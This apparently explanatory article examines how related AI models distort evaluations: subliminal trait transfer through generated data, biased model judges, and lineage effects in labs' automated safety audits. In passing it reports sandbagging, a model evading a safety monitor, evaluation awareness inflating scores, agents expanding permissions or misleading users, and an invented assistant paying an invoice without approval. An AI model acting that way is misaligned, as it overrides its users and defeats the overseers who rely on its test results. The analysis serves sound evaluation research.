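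That goes too far, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Let $p_i$ be model $i$'s forecast, $o$ the outcome, and $q$ the best probability that anyone could have given at the time. Then

$$p_i - o = (p_i - q) + (q - o).$$

The first part is the model's own mistake. The second is luck, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two strangers forecast a series of fair coin tosses, and each gives heads a 40% or 60% chance at random. Their mistakes are independent and have a variance of 0.01, but the luck they share has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

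Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for luck. The average squared error of the human forecasters on Metaculus was 0.084, and the variance of the models' errors comes to about 0.16. If the human error was entirely luck, luck alone would give the models a correlation of about 0.5. Subtracting luck from both the shared and the total error variance leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes, which would make the three models worth about 1.5 forecasters. The real figures could be lower or higher, because the human forecasters also made avoidable mistakes and may have had later news than the models.

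That is still a lot of overlap for models from three companies. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the formula leaves out this shared bias. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' bias varied by topic much as the models' did (a correlation of 0.87), but the comparison covered only five topics. If this explanation is right, the shared bias comes from human writing, and a lineage graph that links models through generated data will not show it.

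Human grades can raise the correlation in the same way luck does. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and a model's error was its rating minus a person's. If that person was unusually harsh about one CV, every model appears too generous on it. With two people's grades for each answer, a tester can avoid this by measuring one judge's errors against the first person's grades and the other judge's errors against the second's. The covariance between those errors then excludes each person's individual quirks.

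### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also come to share a trait because one of them wrote the other's training data, even if the data never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered this in 2025, call it subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment works as follows, according to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as cats. This is the teacher.
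2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats much more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open models. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026), a news report on the study, describes violent tendencies that also passed between models through data with no references to violence.

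*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes several checks from the original study that count against the idea that the numbers contain a hint, such as extra nines because cats have nine lives. Other language models could not identify the trait by reading the numbers. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training, did not reveal it either. Shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer when the teacher and the student started from different models.

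*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a further experiment, which did not involve language. The teacher and student are small networks, each with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, but its extra outputs get no training. The student starts from the same weights the teacher started from and learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then recognise digits far better than chance, although it has never trained on images of them.

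### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. The essential step takes only a few lines of algebra. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction in which acquiring the trait moved them and $\varepsilon$ is a small distance. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J \Delta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

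$$\delta = \eta\varepsilon\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this to the distance between the two models. The squared distance changes by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot\Delta$, which is negative for a small enough step if $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is above zero. The student's weights then move closer to the teacher's, and the student can pick up some of the teacher's preference for cats along with its number habits.

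The theorem describes an idealised case. It assumes small changes, and the student in the number experiment sees sampled numbers rather than the teacher's full probabilities. Li, Ying and colleagues also note that earlier theory treats the teacher's training as a single step, when real training takes many. Most importantly, the theorem covers only models that share starting weights, so it doesn't rule out an effect when the starting weights differ.

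### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning comes from fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. They trained each student model on 10,000 number lists, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B. For wolves, the share of answers that named the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 and fell back at higher ranks. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

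The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An investigator who tests a model without the prompt used in training could therefore miss a strong trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found transfer under full fine-tuning, and also between models that differ in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. In their main number experiment, they fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained many students under different settings, and compared each with a control student that had learnt from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded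 that of every control, and the typical gain when it did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
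| OLMo: different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

("Initial weights" here are the random ones a model has before any training. The theorem is about the weights at the start of fine-tuning, so only the two same-model rows meet its condition.)

Every row is far above chance, so transfer does not require a shared model, but sharing one makes a very large difference with number lists. The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than they suggest. A few effects were large, up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order. In Pythia, though, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

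The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because their designs have little in common. Nief and colleagues used instructions to give chat models a preference for an animal, then counted how often the student named it. Tang and colleagues mostly used much smaller models without chat training (Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters), gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning, and measured the probability of the animal's name as the next word. That probability can rise by a few points without visibly changing the answers. Nief and colleagues also used the same model as teacher and student, so they didn't test transfer between different models.

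The studies disagree more directly about full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues refute the claim that the effect needs LoRA by showing it with full fine-tuning, though only in Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues' null result may also reflect too little data or an unsuitable learning rate. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised its preference for the chosen animal to almost 100% using LoRA, 30,000 number lists and settings chosen by a search. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that training on more number lists shifted a model's internal representation of images further towards the teacher's favourite animal or colour, from 0.81% with 10,000 lists to 5.44% with 100,000.

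Traits transfer more easily between different models when the data is richer than lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this transfer can happen when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. These results are easier to explain than those of the number experiments, because ordinary text can contain faint hints that a filter misses. Such text is also closer to the synthetic data used in practice.

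Tang and colleagues got more consistent results when the student learnt from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, as in some forms of distillation. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and starting from the same model gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include one for the animal's name, even if the name never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the training signal, transfer dropped sharply, and between two sizes of Pythia it almost vanished in one direction.

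Even in the number experiments, the signal may be less hidden than it first appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in those lists. These random numbers still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The original study's shuffling test had suggested that the order of the numbers carried the trait, so how much the order matters seems to differ between models.

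### Traits that arrive in a different form

Testing a student directly for its teacher's known trait can fail because the student may shift more towards a different trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities or animals, and measured how much the student's probability of naming each possible answer rose. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

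Both the object of a teacher's feeling and the feeling itself can change in the student. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, against 8% for the original model. Crimson, however, was the favourite colour in 65% of answers from students whose teacher loved it and 3% from students whose teacher hated it. A developer therefore can't assume that a teacher's dislike will reach the student as a dislike.

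A model can even acquire such a preference without a teacher. In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) trained models on purely random numbers and left selected ones out of the training signal, which changed the models' favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. An unexpected trait in a student therefore does not prove that the student descends from a model with the same trait.

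### What to record, and how to read agreement

Results on both sides of the LoRA dispute show that transfer varies a lot with the training setup and that deleting every mention of a trait does not reliably stop it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a shared starting model made transfer much stronger when students learnt from number lists, but did not consistently do so when they learnt from the teacher's probabilities. Most of the evidence concerns small models and preferences for animals or colours, so it is not yet known how much transfer occurs in a commercial pipeline.

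Developers often create the same-model case, for example when they have one version of a model write training data for the next. Filtering the content of that data is worthwhile, but developers still need to record where the data came from. The record should name the exact version of the generator, the model whose weights it started from, any fine-tuning it had, and the instructions it was following when it wrote the data. In the number experiments, the trait appeared in words only in those instructions.

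Wren started from an open model unrelated to Rowan, so the theorem does not cover it, and any hidden traits would probably pass to it more weakly than to a copy of Rowan. If the company had instead made Wren by fine-tuning a copy of Rowan on Rowan's own conversations, removing every conversation about payments would have been much less reassuring about how Wren handles payments.

Agreement between judges needs the same care. Suppose one in five transcripts is unsafe, and each of three judges passes 95% of the safe transcripts and 20% of the unsafe ones. If the judges err independently, only about 0.2% of the transcripts that all three pass are unsafe. If they always pass and fail the same transcripts, the figure is 5%, the same as with one judge. Three passing verdicts look the same in both cases, so the company would need people to grade a sample of the transcripts to tell which case applies.

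## Measuring how much of a score comes from related models

An investigator who finds that the test writer or the judge is related to the target model still doesn't know how much the relation changed the score. They can estimate this by replacing one related model at a time and comparing the scores.

### Replacing one model at a time

Suppose the company behind Wren, the invented office assistant, runs a new safety test. Rowan Mini, a relative of Wren, writes 500 scenarios, and the unrelated model Larch writes another 500 from the same instructions. Wren goes through all 1,000. Two judges then grade every transcript: Rowan 2, which is related to Wren, and Alder, which isn't. The result is four pass rates, each based on 500 transcripts:

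| Scenarios by | Graded by Rowan 2 (related) | Graded by Alder (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan Mini (related) | 95% | 87% |
| Larch (unrelated) | 88% | 82% |

With neither related model, Wren passes 82%. Adding only the related writer raises this to 87%, so the writer effect is 5 points. Adding only the related judge raises it to 88%, so the judge effect is 6 points. Those add up to 11, but the score with both is 13 points higher. The other 2 points are the interaction:

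$$95 - 87 - 88 + 82 = 2.$$

An interaction above zero would mean that Rowan 2 is especially lenient on scenarios from its own family. Rowan 2 passes 8 points more than Alder on Rowan Mini's scenarios and 6 points more on Larch's.

All four cells are needed because the size of each drop depends on which model is replaced first. Replacing Rowan Mini lowers the score by 7 points when Rowan 2 is the judge, but by only 5 when Alder is.

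In this test, each writer also plays the user in its own scenarios, so the writer effect combines the effects of both roles. To separate them, the company could have Larch play the user in Rowan Mini's scenarios. This would be worth doing for Wren, whose hidden fault appears only when the user doesn't reply.

With 500 transcripts per cell, the standard error of each pass rate is between 1.0 and 1.7 points. If the four cells were independent, the effects would have these 95% intervals:

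| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writer effect | 5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Judge effect | 6 | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Interaction | 2 | −3.6 to 7.6 |
| Total | 13 | 9.1 to 16.9 |

The total is clearly above zero, the writer effect only just is, and the interaction could easily be luck.

The cells aren't independent, because both judges graded the same transcripts. This makes the comparison more precise, since only the transcripts on which the judges disagree add noise. If they disagree on 50 of each writer's 500 transcripts, the interval for the judge effect narrows to 3.3–8.7 points. The interval for the interaction also narrows, but still runs from −1.8 to 5.8 points. Detecting a 2-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 3,700 scenarios from each writer, which is rarely worth running.

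The writer effect may have nothing to do with Wren's lineage, because Rowan Mini may simply write easier scenarios. To check, the company runs Finch, an office assistant unrelated to any of the other models, on both sets. With Alder as the judge, Finch passes 84% of Rowan Mini's scenarios and 81% of Larch's. So 3 of Wren's 5 points may be due to difficulty, which leaves 2 that are particular to Wren. That remainder has a standard error of about 3 points, so the company can't tell whether Rowan Mini's scenarios favour Wren at all. (If the scenarios are easier than real office work, the 3 points still inflate Wren's score, but they inflate every assistant's.)

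Finch can also help explain the judge effect. If Rowan 2 also scores Finch about 6 points higher than Alder does, then it gives higher scores in general, not just to its relatives.

### The debate in information retrieval

The 82% still reflects the judgment of only two unrelated models, which may make the same mistakes. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have argued about this problem for years. Their tests need thousands of judgments about whether a document answers a query, and models now make many of them. But a model that can grade documents for relevance can also rank search results, so the same model can easily end up as both the system being tested and the judge.

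In 2024, the organisers of a task at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, ranked 75 systems twice, once using human grades and once using grades from UMBRELA, a tool that has a GPT model grade documents. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, which is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The organisers suggested that UMBRELA could replace human graders.

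Clarke and Dietz (2024) object in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that the figure is high partly because some of the systems were so poor that any judge could spot them. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, so people and UMBRELA disagreed on the order of 24% of pairs. That matters because researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

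Some of this drop was inevitable because good systems are harder to tell apart and people had graded only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz also picked the top 20 by human grades, so any random error in those grades counts as disagreement. A fair baseline would be how well two groups of human graders agree on the same 20 systems, but Clarke and Dietz don't report this. They accept that noise may explain some of the differences, but argue that the evidence is too weak to justify replacing human graders.

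*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) recalls an automatic evaluation experiment that picked the "relevant" documents at random from those the systems had found. This favoured documents that many systems had found, so the best systems looked as bad as the worst, because both return documents that the others don't.

Clarke and Dietz's simulation is more direct evidence of circularity. They had UMBRELA re-sort each system's submitted list before grading it. The re-sorting improved the systems according to human grades, so developers have a good reason to do it. But UMBRELA's rankings then agreed much less with human rankings, as τ fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and to −0.40 among the top five. UMBRELA scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while people scored them between 0.68 and 0.72.

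The re-sorting probably made the systems more alike, which would lower τ even with a fair judge. The gap in scores is therefore better evidence than τ, although UMBRELA tends to give higher grades than people do anyway. One team had also deliberately exploited the weakness in the real competition by ordering its system's results with GPT-4o's relevance grades. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades.

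Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, ran something close to the crossed design, with people as one of the judges. They compared the word-matching formula BM25, several rankers built on language models, and a "perfect" ranking made from human grades. These are some of the scores for one set of queries:

| Ranker | Graded by people | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Change |
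|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| "Perfect" | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

People put the perfect ranking first, but Gemini 1.5 Pro put every language-model ranker above it. Balog and colleagues conclude that model judges are strongly biased towards rankers built on language models.

The table supports a weaker conclusion because it mostly shows general leniency. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised BM25's score as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash's, even though BM25 involves no language model. Only the perfect ranking's score fell, and its human score was circular because the same human grades were used to build and score the ranking. Some favouritism may be hidden, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was already near the maximum score.

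Circularity can sometimes be controlled. *DoGMaTiQ* found that when its automated grading used a different model family and took its questions from source documents, the grading resisted a system designed to exploit it. The grading also agreed with human rankings almost as well for a group of high-priority systems as for the full set.

Model judges are generally better at ranking systems than at scoring how good each one is. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) compared 42 sets of model-made grades for the same search task. Many sets gave consistent rankings of the systems, but some had higher grades than others. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier studies and suggests a τ of 0.9 as the minimum for replacing human grades. Whether model judges reach that minimum depends on the measure used to rank the systems.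 *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search in Brazilian Portuguese, used the share of relevant documents in the top ten as one measure. On that measure, its model judges reached only 0.79 to 0.87, and some swapped several of the top four systems.

Good rankings therefore can't support a claim that Wren passes 95% of a safety test, which depends on the absolute level.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

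Dietz and colleagues recommend human graders as the main safeguard against circularity. They also advise against using a judge when the system being tested may include the same or a closely related method. Since people can't grade everything, their grades on a sample serve as the independent reference.

The sample should come from the target model's transcripts, chosen at random from each writer's scenarios, not only from the transcripts on which the judges disagree.

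Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use the sample to correct the judge's score. Let $q_1$ be the share of safe transcripts that the judge passes, $q_0$ the share of unsafe ones that it fails, and $\theta$ the true share of safe transcripts. The judge's pass rate is then

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

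Suppose people grade 200 of Wren's 500 transcripts from Larch's scenarios and find 160 safe and 40 unsafe. Alder passed 152 of the safe ones (95%) and failed 24 of the unsafe ones (60%). Its overall pass rate was 82%, so the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.82 + 0.60 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.76.$$

So even the score with no related models was probably too high. But the 95% interval around the 76% is about 10 points either way, while the 200 human grades alone give 80%, plus or minus 5.5. The correction made the estimate less precise, mainly because Alder misses so many unsafe transcripts and the sample has only 40 unsafe transcripts for estimating how often it does.

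Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected score to be more precise than the human grades alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited answers to judge. By their formula, the minimum rises to about 89% when the true pass rate is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

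A second method starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\theta = \text{people's pass rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's pass rate on everything} - \text{judge's pass rate on the sample}).$$

Alder passed 84% of the sample but 82% of all 500 transcripts, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge agrees with people and is about 0.6 here. The estimate is 80 + 0.6 × (82 − 84) = 78.8%, with an interval of about 5 points either way. Alder's verdicts therefore add only a little precision, but they don't make the estimate worse. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ would fall to zero and the estimate would use only the human grades.

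Unsafe transcripts are scarce, so it helps to grade a larger share of the transcripts that the judge failed. The investigator must then weight the results. If people grade all 90 transcripts that Alder failed but only a quarter of those it passed, each graded transcript that Alder passed has to count four times.

Correcting every model's score with the same judge error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified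 the resulting error. The second method, which uses separate human grades for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

(The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma 3, its own relative. A family link doesn't always raise a score.)

Shared error rates are least suitable when the judge is related to one of the models. Reusing them assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, but with preference leakage they also depend on which model wrote it. To correct Rowan 2's grades for Wren, the company therefore needs human grades of Wren's transcripts rather than Finch's.

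A person's grades can also train a replacement judge for a fixed set of topics. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a separate classifier for each search topic on one person's grades. Each classifier is hard to reuse as a search system because it works only for its own topic. The resulting rankings correlated strongly with human rankings.

### How the estimate can go wrong

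*A replacement may be related without anyone knowing.* Suppose Alder had also learned from Rowan's output and passed 86% of the transcripts from Larch's scenarios, while an unrelated judge would have passed 82%. The measured judge effect would then be 2 points instead of 6, and Rowan 2 would look nearly fair.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible example. The study used eight search rankers from three families to judge one another. Each judge tended to rate its own ranker highest, followed by the rest of its family. But monoT5 and RankLLaMA, built on models from different companies, also tended to rate each other's family second and the third family, Rank1, much lower. Both had trained on the same search dataset. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rank1 had trained on it too, and human grades also put Rank1 last. Even so, it is safer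 to test the replacement's lineage and repeat the measurement with a second replacement from a different lineage.

*A weak judge can look like a strict one.* Suppose 80% of the transcripts are safe, and a judge classifies only 75% of each kind correctly. It will pass 65% of all transcripts. Rowan 2 passes 88%, which suggests a judge effect of 23 points, although Rowan 2's pass rate is only 8 points too high. In Balog and colleagues' experiment, the small Gemini 1.0 Nano gave every language-model ranker a lower score than people did, which could be mistaken for strictness, but its agreement with people on individual documents was close to zero. The human sample reveals this problem by showing how many good answers the judge fails.

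*Human graders may rely on models.* Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were more likely to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. Graders should therefore not see the judge's verdict, unless their job is to check a model's grades. In that case, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some wrong grades and rewarding the graders who catch them. Graders may also consult a chatbot, perhaps even Rowan. To check for this, evaluators could include transcripts with faults that Rowan 2 is known to miss and see whether the graders miss them too.

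*The human sample may be too small.* In the sample of 200, Alder passed 4 points more than people did, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 9. If the judge and people disagree on a share $D$ of transcripts, the number of human grades needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(D - d^2)}{d^2}.$$

Alder and the graders disagreed on 12% of the sample, so detecting a 4-point gap would take about 580 grades and a 2-point gap about 2,350. If the company can afford only 200 grades, it should report the whole confidence interval, since a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be as large as 9 points.

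## Who writes and grades the laboratories' safety tests

Large AI developers now have models run and grade many of their safety tests, so the questions about Wren apply to them too. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, in which other models put it in difficult situations and scored what it did. (An aligned model is one that reliably acts as its developers and users legitimately intend.)

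Important safety claims can depend on these scores. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of the four claims supporting this argument relies on the company's alignment assessment, which includes the audit.

### How Petri runs an audit

The open-source tool Petri performs a smaller version of this audit. Anthropic describes these steps:

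1. Researchers write seed instructions, which are short descriptions in ordinary language of what to test.
2. For each seed, an auditor model plans a scenario and plays everything around the target model. It writes the system prompt and the user's messages, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
3. The target model responds as it would to a real user.
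4. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy).
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Suppose a tester uses Petri on Wren with the seed "The user is away. See whether the assistant pays an invoice without approval." The auditor invents an inbox and a payment tool, and doesn't reply when Wren asks for approval. Wren pays the invoice, and the judge has to decide whether that was acceptable. If the seed hadn't mentioned the user's absence, an auditor like Rowan Mini would have replied, and the test would have missed the fault. A judge that shared Rowan's tendency to go ahead after a short wait might have judged the payment acceptable.

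A related model can enter at almost every step:

| Step | What the related model does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | Drafts the seeds, or is the model on which researchers try them out | No seed covers a fault that this model lacks |
| Realism check | Asks the auditor to rewrite implausible messages | It removes situations that do occur in real use |
| Auditor | Plays the user and the tools | Its habits keep some faults from appearing |
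| Judge | Scores the transcripts | It favours a familiar style or makes the target's mistakes |
| Human review | Supplies the scores that decide what people read | Nobody reads the transcripts in which it missed a fault |

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the second version of the tool, which added the realism check. The paper also advises researchers to try draft seeds on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find weak seeds, but researchers could also discard a seed that would catch only a newer or unrelated model.

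Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has an example of the last row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, looking for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Researchers read the 20 that scored above a threshold and judged that one showed real signs of sandbagging. If they had also read a random sample of the rest, they could have roughly estimated how many cases Sonnet 4.6 missed.

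Related models can also work on the software that runs the tests. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, and that a misaligned model could exploit such access.

A related grader can also make the target look more dangerous. In SHADE-Arena, another test in the Mythos Preview card, the target tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The monitor was based on Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview evaded it about 4–5% of the time. If the two models share a blind spot, the monitor will miss more attempts than an unrelated one would, making Mythos Preview look more dangerous.

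### Mythos Preview as its own auditor

Anthropic's internal audit works like Petri but has more scenarios, about 1,150, and people wrote most of the descriptions. Until April 2026, the company always used a version with reduced guardrails of an earlier frontier model as the auditor, partly to keep models from grading their own outputs favourably. But the auditor was still a Claude model, and judges can favour the outputs of a model from the same family almost as much as their own.

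Mythos Preview complicated this arrangement because it was far better than earlier models at drawing out concerning behaviour in realistic scenarios, so a weaker auditor alone would have found fewer faults. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with a reduced-guardrail version of Opus 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The two runs together included about 2,300 investigations of each target model.

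The company reports that the choice of auditor changed the detailed findings but not the overall trends, and that it saw no sign of self-favouring bias. Specifically, it says it checked for reversals and found no measure on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an earlier model in one audit and significantly better in the other.

This check can miss a substantial bias. Suppose an older and a newer model each judge both models, lower scores are better, and each judge takes 0.4 off its own score (the figures are invented):

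| Target | True score | Older model as judge | Newer model as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Newer model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The newer model wins under both judges, so the bias affects only the size of its lead, which is 0.1 when the older model judges and 0.9 when the newer one does. Half the difference between these leads is 0.4, the amount by which each judge favours itself. Readers can't calculate this from Anthropic's main chart because it averages the two audits.

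Averaging cancels the two biases when the models are compared, so the average lead is the true 0.5. But both averages are 0.2 too low, and a third model that wasn't a judge would get no such reduction. If both judges were lenient towards every Claude model, all those models' scores would fall together, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal the leniency.

Anthropic also changed the auditor and the judge at the same time. A stronger auditor exposes more faults and a lenient judge overlooks some, so the two effects could partly cancel. Having each judge grade the transcripts the other judge graded would separate the effects without new investigations.

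The choice of scenarios adds a smaller bias, which Anthropic acknowledges in the card. Some investigations continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had behaved badly. A new model with equally serious faults in different situations would look safer than those two. Anthropic expected this to favour Sonnet 4.6 slightly, since none of the sessions came from that model.

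### Later system cards

To audit Claude Opus 4.8, which was released after Mythos Preview, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7. The target therefore no longer graded itself, but all the models were still Claude models. Opus 4.7 also summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Anthropic warns in the card that those scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases.

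The newest model doesn't always do best in the audits. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly regressed on overall misaligned behaviour. In the same card, Anthropic treats a test of influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. The same concern could apply to any audit in which a model plays the user.

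The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also reports results from models that grade what happens inside the target. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the target's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of transcripts at least a 6 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that the target treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the target's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be too good even if the auditor and judge are unrelated to it.

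Claude also reviews some of the finished documents. The August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Anthropic has published a similar review of an alignment assessment. Such a review may catch contradictions or missing evidence, but approval from a Claude model adds little independent support to a conclusion that other Claude models helped to reach.

### The objection about shared assumptions

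Outside critics of the cards argue that models of one family may agree because they share assumptions. If the auditor, judge and target all treat a certain action as harmless, the auditor may not try to elicit it and the judge may not penalize it. Agreement between two Claude auditors would then show that Claude models are consistent with one another, but not that the target is safe.

Anthropic's most direct evidence on favouritism is a test in the Mythos Preview card. A small model from Anthropic's Haiku line produced transcripts of an AI agent, some of which showed unacceptable behaviour, such as the agent expanding its own permissions or misleading the user. The model being tested then scored how safe the behaviour was. The researchers told it in some cases that the transcript came from Claude and in others that it came from another frontier model, then compared the scores.

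Older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 were more lenient when Claude appeared to be the author, especially after a reminder that they were Claude themselves. Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured Claude in three of the four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was under 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

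A simple model of the score makes it clear what this can rule out. Let

$$s = q + aL + bR + e,$$

where $q$ is the score that the transcript deserves, $L$ is 1 if the instructions name Claude as the author and 0 if they name another model, $R$ is how closely the text resembles the judge's own writing, and $e$ is the judge's error about what happened or whether it was acceptable. The number $a$ is the bonus for the name and $b$ is the bonus for the style. Changing only the name leaves everything else the same, so

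$$s_{\text{Claude}} - s_{\text{other}} = a.$$

The test therefore gives good evidence that $a$ is small for the newer models, at least on transcripts like these. Style and shared errors cancel in the subtraction, so the result would be the same whether they were large or zero. Anthropic chose a separate model to write the transcripts so that the test would not depend on whether a judge could recognise its own work.

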